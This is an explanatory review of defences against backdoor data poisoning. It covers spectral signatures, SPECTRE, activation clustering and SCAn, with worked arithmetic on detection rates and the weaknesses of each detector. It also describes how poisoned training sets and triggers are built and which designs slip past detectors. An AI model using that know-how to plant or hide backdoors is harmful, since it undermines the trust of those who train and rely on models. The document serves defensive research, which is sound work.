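# Detecting backdoor-poisoned training examples in a model's representations, with one trigger and with many

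## Backdoor poisoning, learned representations and what counts as detection

A backdoor attack gives a machine-learning model a hidden behaviour. The model works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an answer chosen by the attacker. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a phrase or a slight distortion of an image. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker creates this behaviour by altering or adding a small number of training examples that pair the trigger with the chosen answer. These are the poisoned examples, and their label is the target class. Work on such attacks against neural networks multiplied from 2017 onwards, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020).

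Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because test sets contain no triggers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), poisoning changed the accuracy of handwritten-digit classifiers by at most 1.15 percentage points. But the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was between 97% and 100% in every condition, for both the digits and a dataset of clothing images.

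The running example is an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each. An attacker takes 500 pictures of trucks, marks each by setting one pixel to a fixed colour, and adds them to the collection with the label "deer". Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested this attack in *SPECTRE*. With 500 poisoned images, the trained network classified 94% of marked test images as deer, compared with 89% for 250 poisoned images and 63% for 125. Accuracy on unmarked images stayed near 93%, about the same as for a network trained without poisoned images. In the 500-image attack, the deer class holds 5,500 examples, and the defender wants to identify the 500 that are trucks.

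### Who controls what

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) sets out the usual threat model. The attacker can see and alter the training data and knows the network's architecture and training procedure, but the defender trains the model, using data from a source that may be corrupt. The defender therefore has every poisoned example and can compute anything from the trained network. Gao and colleagues list other ways to insert a backdoor, such as outsourced training, a doctored pretrained model or bits flipped in memory after deployment. An attacker who uses these methods need not give the defender any poisoned data, so the defender may have no poisoned examples to inspect.

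Papers differ on what else the defender has or knows. Hayase and colleagues assume no trusted clean data, whereas Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, allow 250 examples guaranteed to be clean. Tran and colleagues give their detector an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, assumes a defender who doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the amount of poison. That assumption is more realistic, and results that depend on a known poison count somewhat overstate a detector's performance.

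"Backdoor detection" also refers to two tasks besides finding poisoned training examples. One is deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) reports a score of 0.817 for classifying twenty networks, ten clean and ten poisoned, where guessing would score 0.5. The score doesn't measure how many poisoned images a defender could remove from a dataset. The other task is screening inputs while the model is in use. Detectors of this kind check, for instance, whether a prediction stays stable when the input is corrupted, but they add delay and raise false alarms (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, 2025).

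### Why the search takes place in representations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the output of the one before into a new list of numbers. An input's representation at a given layer is the list that layer computes for it. Early layers respond to things like edges, and later ones respond to the features the network uses to classify the input. Detectors usually use the later layers. A representation can be larger than the input itself. Hayase and colleagues work with 4,096 numbers per image, more than the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

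The trigger in the running example alters three of those 3,072 values. Deer photographs vary so much in background, pose and light that a change this small doesn't stand out. Tran and colleagues tried their outlier method directly on the pixels and could not detect the poison, even with the random flips and shifts of training switched off so that the mark stayed in one place. The same method separated 500 poisoned images from 5,000 clean ones when they applied it to the representations of a late layer. The choice of statistic still mattered, because the lengths of the representation vectors overlapped heavily between the two groups.

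Training causes the difference, because everything in a marked truck picture except the pixel indicates "truck", so the network has to carry the pixel forward as a strong signal to fit the label "deer". *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes this in terms of gradients, the adjustments that each batch of examples makes to the network's weights. A trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so its adjustments add up across the batch, while those from the varied features of clean images partly cancel.

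Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a small case exactly. Their model is one neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which learns to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one cloud by a trigger of strength α and flips the labels. If the feature direction u is at right angles to the trigger, training sets β to exactly zero. The neuron is then a linear classifier, and the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as π^(−1/2). If u lines up with the trigger, the poison switches β on, and the needed strength grows only as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

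A fixed random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to any trigger, so the advantage depends on the network learning its features. The exact calculation assumes that u aligns with the trigger, but when Seddik and Seddik trained all the parameters together, u reached 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap, so training on the poisoned data created a trigger detector inside the network. Their theorem concerns how easily a backdoor takes hold and doesn't directly address how easily a defender can find the poisoned examples.

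According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the trigger moves inputs into a region of the trained network's representation space that the last layer maps to the target class, whatever the picture shows. Each trigger has a measurable shift, which is the mean representation of its poisoned examples minus the mean representation of the clean examples in the target class. Many detectors rely on the stronger assumption of latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinguishable groups in representation space. The account of training above does not guarantee this. Alex and colleagues found that a network learned some triggers faster than it learned clean CIFAR-10 images, and others more slowly.

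### The measures

The detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that a detector flags or removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags or removes. Because clean examples far outnumber poisoned ones, even a small false positive rate can mean discarding many clean examples. *SCR* (2026), a detector, catches at least 98% of poisoned examples in every setting tested, with a mean false positive rate under 2%. On a set of 50,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, a detector with rates of exactly 98% and 2% would remove 490 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, would be about a third.

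On a dataset with no poison, the detection rate is undefined and the relevant measure is the false positive rate. Gao and colleagues complained in 2020 that most studies left this rate out. The *SCR* experiments include a test on clean data, in which the detector removed nothing. Tamang ran the same kind of test on a clustering detector, which flagged about 3% of clean CIFAR-10 in two of five training runs and nothing in the other three, for reasons that remain unexplained.

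Many detectors give each example a suspicion score instead of a verdict. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises these scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When poison is rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still be poor at picking out poisoned examples. In one of Tamang's runs on chest X-rays, with 235 poisoned images among 4,708, a detector had an AUROC of 0.941, yet only 31% of the poisoned images were among the 235 with the highest scores. At that AUROC, a poisoned image scores lower, on average, than 5.9% of the 4,473 clean images, or about 264, which is more than the number of poisoned images. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reports a stricter measure for models trained on pairs of images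 and text, the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches every poisoned example.

Other detectors have a removal budget, a fixed number of the most suspicious examples to discard. Tran and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples, and Hayase and colleagues kept that rule. With the resulting budget of 750 in the running example, even a perfect detector would remove 250 real deer along with all 500 trucks, for a false positive rate of 5%. Tran and colleagues do not identify the target class first, so their procedure removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, at least 7,000 of them clean.

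A removal budget also sets a chance baseline for detection, equal to the fraction of the training set discarded. Discarding 750 of 5,500 examples at random catches, on average, 13.6% of the poisoned ones, or about 68 of the 500. Any detection rate under a removal budget should be compared with the baseline for that budget, and a rate well below it means that the scores rank poisoned examples as more ordinary than clean ones. Alex and colleagues' own defence, which tracks how the loss on each example changes during training, always discards 40% of the training set, so its baseline is 40%.

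The defender ultimately cares about the attack success rate after retraining on the remaining data. This rate does not closely follow the detection rate. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, the detector missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

### Ten per cent of what?

Detectors of this family mostly examine one class at a time, so the relevant quantity is the poisoned share of the class. The 500 trucks are 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set but 9.1% of the deer class. Tamang gives the general rule for an attacker who relabels existing images. If the poison makes up a fraction p of the dataset and the target class originally made up a fraction q, the poisoned share of the class is p/(q + p). For CIFAR-10, where q is 0.1, poisoning 1% of the dataset gives 9.1%, 5% gives a third, and 10% gives a half. At 10%, the poisoned examples are no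 longer a minority of the class, so the assumption behind outlier detection no longer holds.

Authors also quote rates against different totals. Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, alter examples that already belong to the target class and leave their labels alone (clean-label poisoning), and they count the rate within that class. The same "10%" then covers very different attacks:

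| Source | "10%" is a share of | Poisoned examples | Share of the examined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayase and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | clean examples in the target class | 500 | 9.1% |
| Riaño and colleagues, N-MNIST (event-camera digits) | all examples in the target class | 592 | 10% |
| Tamang, CIFAR-10 | the whole training set | 5,000 | 50% |

### Four things called "multi-trigger"

A poisoned training set may contain more than one trigger, whether from one attacker or from several working independently. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-trigger attack as one whose poisoned set is a union of subsets, each made with its own triggering function. This definition covers arrangements that present a detector with quite different patterns.

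Several triggers can share one target class. For example, a red pixel, a blue pixel and a faint stripe can all be paired with the label "deer". The deer class then contains several poisoned groups, each with its own shift in representation.

In Alex and colleagues' experiments, every attack has its own target class, so a detector that examines one class at a time has at most one trigger to find in each. Li and colleagues include a variant in which every trigger changes an image's label to the next class. With ten triggers and 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, each class then receives roughly 500 poisoned images, about 50 from each trigger. If the ten triggers instead share one target, all 5,000 poisoned images are in that class and outnumber its clean images.

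Hayase and colleagues' "m-way" attack divides the poisoned images into m groups and marks each group with a different pixel. At test time all m pixels appear together, which strengthens the trigger, so the attack success rate does not show whether any one pixel would work alone.

Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a second network generates a trigger tailored to each image, so no two poisoned examples need to share a pattern. Li and colleagues count such a generator as one of their ten triggers because a single function produces all the variants, although counting visible patterns would give hundreds.

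### Two ways to add triggers

An experiment measuring how detection changes with the number of triggers can hold fixed either the total number of poisoned examples or the number per trigger. In a fixed-total design, adding triggers leaves fewer poisoned examples for each one. Hayase and colleagues use this design, with 500 poisoned images in total whether there are one, two or three trigger pixels. In a fixed-per-trigger design, each added trigger brings its own poisoned examples. Alex and colleagues include every attack at full strength in this way, and together the attacks poison about 8% of CIFAR-10.

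The arithmetic of the running example shows how far the two diverge when all triggers target deer and the removal budget stays at 1.5 times the poison:

| Triggers | Fixed total: examples per trigger | Fixed total: chance baseline | Fixed per trigger: total poisoned | Fixed per trigger: share of class | Fixed per trigger: chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 13.6% | 500 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
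| 2 | 250 | 13.6% | 1,000 | 16.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 100 | 13.6% | 2,500 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 50 | 13.6% | 5,000 | 50% | 75% |

A fixed-total experiment tests whether an attacker can hide a given quantity of poison by spreading it across more triggers. Each trigger gets weaker as its share shrinks, so a fall in detection means little unless the backdoors still work, and results need to include the attack success rate alongside the detection rate. A fixed-per-trigger experiment shows what a defender faces as more attacks arrive. The total then grows with the number of triggers, and a detector may do better or worse simply because there is more poison in the class. The removal budget can also distort the detection rate. If the budget stays at 750 examples while the poison grows to 5,000, even a perfect detector catches only 15% of the poison. If the budget grows with the poison, random removal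 catches 75%.

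## Detectors that look for unusual directions of variance

When poisoned examples share a trigger, their representations are shifted to one side of the clean ones, so the class varies more in that direction than clean data would. Some detectors therefore look for a direction in which a class varies a great deal, or more than clean data should, and discard the examples that lie furthest out along it.

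### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018 and called the extra spread a spectral signature. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take one class and compute the representation of each of its n examples.
3. Subtract the class mean from every representation and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction of length one along which the rows vary most.
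5. Give each example the score τ = ((h − m)·v)², where h is its representation and m is the class mean.
6. Discard the highest scorers, up to the removal budget of 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples.
7. Do the same for every other class, then retrain the network from new random weights.

The top singular value of M is the square root of the sum of all the scores, so it measures how far the class spreads along v. The score squares the projection because the sign of v is arbitrary, so the poisoned examples may have either large positive or large negative projections.

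The experiments used a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network built from blocks called residual units, trained on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues took representations from the second-to-last unit. Many of the later layers worked, but on average the detector removed the most poisoned images at this one. Each attack marked images from one class with a coloured pixel, X or L and gave them the label of another class. In two of these attacks, Tran and colleagues recorded the three largest singular values with and without the poison:

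| Examples in the class | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

The planes raised the top singular value of the bird class from 1,194 to 1,613. The new second value is close to the old first, and the new third is close to the old second, so the planes seem to have added one direction at the top and moved the existing ones down a place. The cars seem to have done the same to the cat class.

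The size of the increase also makes sense. Adding the planes moved the class mean by 6.19. If there were 500 planes among 5,500 images, the shift was eleven times as long, about 68, and a shift of that length would by itself give M a singular value of about 1,450. (The paper's text and its table caption disagree on whether the values belong to M or to its covariance matrix, and this arithmetic fits M.)

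Tran and colleagues ran eighteen attacks on the ResNet, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned images. With 500, the detector always removed at least 493. With 250, it removed all of them in nine attacks and missed 57 in the worst case. Most of the misses came from weak backdoors: the detector missed between 1 and 57 images in the six 250-image attacks with a success rate below 90%, and never more than one in the other twelve. This fits the idea that the network amplifies a trigger as it learns to rely on it, since a partly learned trigger would leave a weaker signature. On VGG, an older network design, 250 images were often too few to plant the backdoor, and with 500 the detector missed at most 23.

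Poisoned examples might be harder to detect in a varied class, so Tran and colleagues tested the method after merging cats and dogs into a single class, "pets". When they labelled marked cars as pets, the detector missed none of them in eight runs. It missed at most six when they labelled marked pets as cars.

The squared score can't separate poisoned from clean examples when each group makes up half of the class, however long the shift. Suppose poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of the class and the shift has length D. The class mean is then εD from the clean mean and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned mean. When ε is small, the poisoned examples are much further from the class mean than the clean ones, but when ε is one half, the two distances are equal. On CIFAR-10, poison makes up half of the target class when it makes up 10% of the dataset.

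### When the top direction is the wrong one

If clean deer photographs differ from one another in background or pose more than the poisoned images differ from them, v follows the background or pose, and the poisoned images get unremarkable scores. Hayase and colleagues found in 2021 that this was common. On the one-pixel attack from trucks to deer, the plain spectral detector removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, but only 103 when there were 250 and none when there were 125. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, it removed 19 of 500, when discarding 750 images at random would have caught about 68. That attack still had a success rate of 97.5%, which shows that a strong backdoor can leave its signature in a direction the detector doesn't examine.

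Looking at a second direction does not always help. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied traffic-sign images in *PiDAn*, under an attack whose poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class. The poisoned and clean representations overlapped heavily along the top two directions. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, reached only 68% to 77% accuracy on three pairs of groups, even when trained on the true labels.

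A small example shows the failure and its remedy. Suppose each representation has two coordinates, x and y, with eight clean examples at (±10, ±1) and (±4, ±1) and two poisoned ones at (1, 5) and (−1, 5). The clean examples have mean (0, 0), variance 58 along x and variance 1 along y. The poisoned examples are five clean standard deviations from the clean mean along y, but the clean data hardly vary in that direction.

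The ten examples together have mean (0, 1) and covariance matrix

[46.6, 0; 0, 4.8].

The top direction is therefore x, and the spectral score is x². The outer clean examples score 100, the inner ones 16 and the poisoned ones 1. With a removal budget of three, the detector discards three clean examples and keeps both poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the class rises from 20% to 29%.

Whitening removes the problem by dividing each coordinate by its clean standard deviation, so that clean data have variance 1 in every direction. Here x becomes x/7.6 and y stays as it is. The covariance matrix of the whitened data, measured around the clean mean, is

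[0.80, 0; 0, 5.8].

Now y is the top direction. The poisoned examples score 25 along it and every clean example scores 1.

Whitening requires the clean covariance, but the defender has only the mixture. Whitening the ten examples with their own covariance makes the variance exactly 1 along both axes, so there is no top direction to find. An example's squared length still carries a little information. Averaged over the two coordinates, it is 1.68 for the poisoned examples and as high as 1.49 for the clean ones, compared with 12.5 and 1.36 after whitening with the clean covariance.

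The example is a small-scale variant of a construction by Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. They put all the poison at one point along a direction of low clean variance, and showed that filtering without whitening can only raise the poisoned share. Whitening with the ordinary covariance also fails if the detector then relies on a single top direction. This whitening gives every direction the same variance, so in high dimensions the direction the detector picks is almost certainly close to orthogonal to the poison.

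### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues designed SPECTRE to estimate the clean covariance from the contaminated data. It works on the target class's representations in four stages.

SPECTRE first reduces the dimension by centring the representations and projecting them onto their top k singular directions. A CIFAR-10 class has about 5,000 examples, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions reliably, because the number of examples needed grows with the square of the dimension.

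SPECTRE's second stage estimates the clean mean and covariance with methods from robust statistics, which are designed for partly corrupted data. To avoid needing the mean first, it pairs up examples, subtracts one from the other and divides by √2. The differences have mean zero and, for clean pairs, the same covariance as the clean data. If clean data follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), their covariance determines how much any quadratic function of the coordinates should vary. The estimator finds the quadratic function whose variance most exceeds that prediction. If the excess is small, it accepts the current covariance. Otherwise, it discards the points where the function is extreme and repeats the calculation. It then estimates the mean similarly, by trimming points along any direction in which the whitened data still vary too much.

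In the third stage, SPECTRE whitens every example, clean or poisoned, with these estimates. If μ and C are the estimated clean mean and covariance, an example with reduced representation g becomes

h' = C^(−1/2)(g − μ).

Clean examples should now have variance close to 1 in all k directions, so a direction with much more variance suggests poison. The last stage gives each example a quantum entropy score and removes those with the highest scores, using the same removal budget as before.

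Real representations can violate the Gaussian assumption by having heavy tails, meaning that clean examples lie far from the mean more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. The robust estimator can misclassify these examples as corrupted, which is one reason k must be chosen carefully.

### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, there are two natural ways to score an example. One is its squared length, which counts all directions equally. The other is its squared projection on the top direction, as in spectral signatures. The quantum entropy score covers the range between them. Let S be the covariance matrix of the whitened data, ‖S‖ its largest eigenvalue (the variance along the top direction) and I the identity matrix. The score is

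τ = h'ᵀQh' / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)).

Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of S and exponentiates the eigenvalues, so the score is a weighted average of squared projections. If S has variance λ_j along the direction v_j, then

τ = Σ w_j (v_j·h')², where w_j is proportional to exp(α(λ_j − 1)/(‖S‖ − 1)).

When α is 0, every weight is 1/k and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows, the weight of each direction relative to the top one is exp(−α(‖S‖ − λ_j)/(‖S‖ − 1)), which shrinks to zero unless λ_j equals ‖S‖. In the limit, only the top direction has any weight, and the score is (v₁·h')².

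Hayase and colleagues set α to 4 in all their experiments. With this setting, a direction with a variance of 1, the same as clean data, gets 1.8% of the top direction's weight, and a direction with half the top direction's excess variance gets 13.5%. In the two-dimensional example, the poisoned examples score 24.6 and every clean example scores about 1.

The score comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. They were concerned with outliers of several kinds, which can lie in several directions at once, so that a detector using only the top direction misses most of them. Their solution was to look for a whole distribution over directions, written as a matrix U with non-negative eigenvalues that sum to 1. They choose the U that maximises

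α⟨U, S⟩ + entropy(U).

The first term is the average variance of the data over the chosen directions. The second is the quantum entropy of U, which is larger when U spreads its weight over more directions. The objective is largest at U = exp(αS)/Tr exp(αS). Each example's score is the average of its squared projections onto the directions, weighted by U.

One of Dong and colleagues' tests resembles a backdoor with many triggers, but it used no labels or neural network. They took about 4,500 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 500 outliers, divided the outliers into groups, and set one pixel to a constant value in each group. They whitened the raw pixels using a separate sample of about 5,000 ordinary images. Over a wide range of α, the quantum entropy score had a higher mean AUROC than either the squared length or the top direction, by at least one standard deviation. In synthetic data, as the number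 of outlier directions increased, its lead over the top direction grew and the best α fell. Dong and colleagues suggested α = 4 as a rule of thumb.

In their experiments, Dong and colleagues divide S by ‖S‖. In SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues first subtract the identity from S, so that only variance above the clean level counts. This matters when the signature is faint. If the top direction has variance 1.2 and α = 4, a clean direction gets 51% of the top direction's weight under Dong and colleagues' scaling, but only 1.8% under SPECTRE's.

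Hayase and colleagues compared values of α on three attacks and counted the poisoned images that the detector missed:

| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisoned | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisoned | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top direction did worst on the one-pixel attack, which had the most poisoned images. After whitening, its 500 images varied widely in many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees away from the shift. Squared length worked well on this attack because the poisoned vectors were long. The 62 images of the three-pixel attack stood out in only one direction, and because squared length adds up all directions, ordinary variation in the others hid that signal.

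### Choosing k and the target class

No fixed number of dimensions, k, works for every attack. In one attack with 500 poisoned images, SPECTRE worked only when k was at most about 55, because the clean data was not well-behaved in the directions beyond that. In another, with only 31 poisoned images, k had to be at least 85, because so few poisoned images don't affect the leading directions.

The defender can't choose the k with the best detection rate without knowing which examples are poisoned. Instead, for each k, Hayase and colleagues run SPECTRE, remove the suspects, compute the ordinary covariance of the remaining examples, and use it to whiten the whole class, suspects included. They choose the k that gives the class the highest mean quantum entropy score. If SPECTRE removed the poison, the covariance comes from clean examples, and the poisoned examples stand far out after whitening.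 If it removed the wrong examples, the poison still contributes to the covariance, so whitening makes the poisoned examples harder to distinguish.

| Choice of k | Mean detection rate | Lowest detection rate on any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

Hayase and colleagues use the same quantity to identify the target class. They compute it for every class and every k, and select the class with the highest value. This was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%. But the rule always selects exactly one class, so it would select one even in a clean dataset, and would miss the others if several attacks had different targets. Wang, Hayase and colleagues use a looser rule. They compare the mean score of the suspects in each class with that of the other examples, and filter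 only the top fifth of classes.

Both of Hayase and colleagues' procedures still require an assumed number of poisoned examples. An overestimate does little harm to the detection rate. In three attacks, SPECTRE had found nearly all the poison it would find by the time it had discarded as many images as there were poisoned ones. Discarding more mostly removes clean images. An underestimate is worse because it limits how many examples the detector can remove.

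### What each step contributes

In SPECTRE's ablation, Hayase and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time. The comparisons of α and k are part of this ablation, and the rest concerns whitening. One version omits whitening, and another whitens with the ordinary covariance of the contaminated data. Both keep the adaptive k and the quantum entropy score. The table gives the number of poisoned images removed in attacks with a single trigger.

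| Trigger | Poisoned | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Full SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Wave | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Wave | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Wave | 125 | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Clean-label, small perturbation | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label, generated image | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

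The version without whitening differs from plain spectral signatures in its adaptive k and its quantum entropy score, and how much these helped varied widely. On the pixel attack with 250 poisoned images, they raised the number of poisoned images removed only from 103 to 131, and on the attacks with one wave trigger they made no difference. But they raised it from 47 to 246 on the clean-label attack with 250 generated images, and from 176 to 457 on an attack with two wave triggers and 500 poisoned images. Ordinary whitening recovered much of the poison in some attacks and nearly all of it in the clean-label ones. This is more than the theoretical argument against it might suggest, because that argument concerns a detector that uses only the top direction, while squared length keeps some information, as it did in the two-dimensional example. On the attack with two wave triggers, however, ordinary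 whitening reduced the number removed from 457 to 407. Robust estimation raised it to 493, and the full method's detection rate stayed above 97% in all eighteen attacks of the ablation, including those with two or three triggers.

### Later tests of SPECTRE

Wang, Hayase and colleagues gave the first theoretical guarantee for this kind of filter in 2022, but found a setting in which it fails. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without handing over their raw data, so SPECTRE has to filter the average representations that clients report. With 3% of clients malicious, the attack success rate on handwritten characters eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, although it rose most slowly under SPECTRE. A few poisoned updates got through in each round and accumulated over 12,000 rounds. The researchers kept SPECTRE as the filter and added a second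 model, which was trained only on filtered updates and whose training was stopped early. This kept the attack success rate at 0.13%.

In November 2026, *SCR* tested SPECTRE more broadly, comparing it with newer detectors on up to twelve attacks per dataset. It gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned examples. The SCR detector, which used 30 trusted clean images per class, still had a higher average detection rate than SPECTRE on every dataset, always above 99.5%.

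Small classes should make poison harder for SPECTRE to detect. CIFAR-100, one of the datasets, has 100 classes of 500 training images, so the robust estimator has a tenth as many clean examples per class as on CIFAR-10. If an attacker relabels 1% of CIFAR-100, 500 poisoned images join about 500 clean ones in the target class, so the poison is no longer the small minority that robust estimation assumes.

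## Detectors that look for clusters, distances and feature correlations

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for directions in which a class varies too much, and both need an assumed number of poisoned examples. Other detectors look for the poisoned group or measure how far each example lies from clean data, and most of them don't need that number.

### Activation clustering

A backdoored traffic-sign classifier may give the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a sticker, but for different reasons. It recognises the first by their ordinary features and the second by the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should show in the last hidden layer. Their detector has four steps:

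1. Train a network on the suspect data and record each example's representation at the last hidden layer.
2. Take one class at a time and reduce each representation to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which finds directions that are statistically independent of one another.
3. Split the class into two clusters with 2-means.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The 2-means algorithm starts with two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples and repeats until nothing changes. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between examples and their centres. The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poison, so detection depends on the fourth step, for which Chen and colleagues proposed three tests.

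The test that takes the least compute compares the sizes of the two clusters within a class. A clean class should split roughly in half, while a poisoned one should split into a large cluster of clean examples and a small cluster of poisoned ones.

Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well a clustering fits the data. For each example, let a be the mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and b the mean distance to the members of the other cluster. The example's score is

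s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the clustering is the average over all examples. It is close to 1 for two compact, distant clusters and close to 0 when the split is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues suggested treating a class as poisoned above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

The third test, reclassification, retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then classifies the cluster's examples. Clean examples should mostly be classified as their training label, and poisoned ones as the class they came from. The score is the number of examples classified as their training label divided by the number classified as the most common other class. A score below 1 indicates poison.

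Chen and colleagues applied the tests to ten classes of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, with and without poison:

| Measure | Poisoned classes | The same classes without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Reclassification score | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

Only reclassification left a wide gap. The clustering itself put 99.97% of examples in the right cluster when 10% of each digit class was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. It also worked on a class that merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, with poison taken from 4, 5 and 6. Chen and colleagues described some of the tests as having multiple backdoors, but these tests varied the source class of the poisoned images, not the trigger.

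Later work found the decision rules unreliable. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the silhouette threshold missed more than half of the attacks on one network, although 2-means separated the poison well when the defender already knew the target class. The detector's released code uses the size test and treats any cluster with less than 35% of the class's examples as poison. In *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of malware classifiers, this rule flagged a class that contained no poison. It would also have flagged two of Chen and colleagues' ten clean classes, because their smaller clusters held only 30% of the examples.

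### SCAn

Activation clustering works especially poorly against source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes. To learn such a trigger, the network has to combine it with the rest of the image, so the poisoned representations move closer to the clean ones. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on traffic signs. With its threshold set to catch 95% of target classes, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of clean classes, while the paper's detector, SCAn, flagged 0.15%. Against ordinary triggers, neither detector flagged any clean classes at that setting.

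SCAn borrows information from the other classes. It treats each representation r as the sum of two parts,

r = μ + e,

where μ is the same for every example of a class and e is variation such as pose or lighting. In face recognition, μ would stand for the person and e for the expression and the angle of the head. Tang and colleagues assume that e follows the same Gaussian distribution in every class. A poisoned class then contains two groups with different class parts, μ₁ and μ₂, and the same kind of variation around each.

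The detector first estimates the covariance S of the variation from clean, labelled examples. It then divides each class into two groups by an iterative procedure. It assigns examples to groups at random, estimates the two means, finds the boundary that best separates them given S, reassigns the examples and repeats. Finally, it tests whether two groups fit the class better than one, using the likelihood ratio

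J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)],

where μ is now the mean for the whole class and μ_j the mean of the group to which the example belongs. J is large when examples lie much closer to their own group's mean than to the class mean. Two groups always fit at least a little better than one, so SCAn compares classes with one another. It rescales J, measures how far each class lies from the median class, and flags those more than e² ≈ 7.4 robust standard deviations away.

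The main experiments used 10% of the dataset as clean data, and the comparison with activation clustering used 1,000 clean images. In one test on traffic signs, clean data amounting to 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and in another, SCAn still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. SCAn's comparison with the median class requires most classes to be free of poison. When Tang and colleagues gave every trigger its own target class and allowed 1% clean data, SCAn began to miss target classes once there were eight triggers.

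### The size of the poisoned group

Both methods find small groups harder to detect than large ones. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes a "uniform effect" in k-means, a tendency to return clusters of similar size even when the true groups are very unequal. The reason is that splitting a class into clusters of n₁ and n₂ examples, with means a distance d apart, reduces the total squared distance by

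n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · d².

The factor in front of d² is 146 for 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean examples, and 1,288 when the same class is split into two equal halves. The poisoned group therefore has to be about three times as far from the clean examples as the two halves are from each other to give the same reduction.

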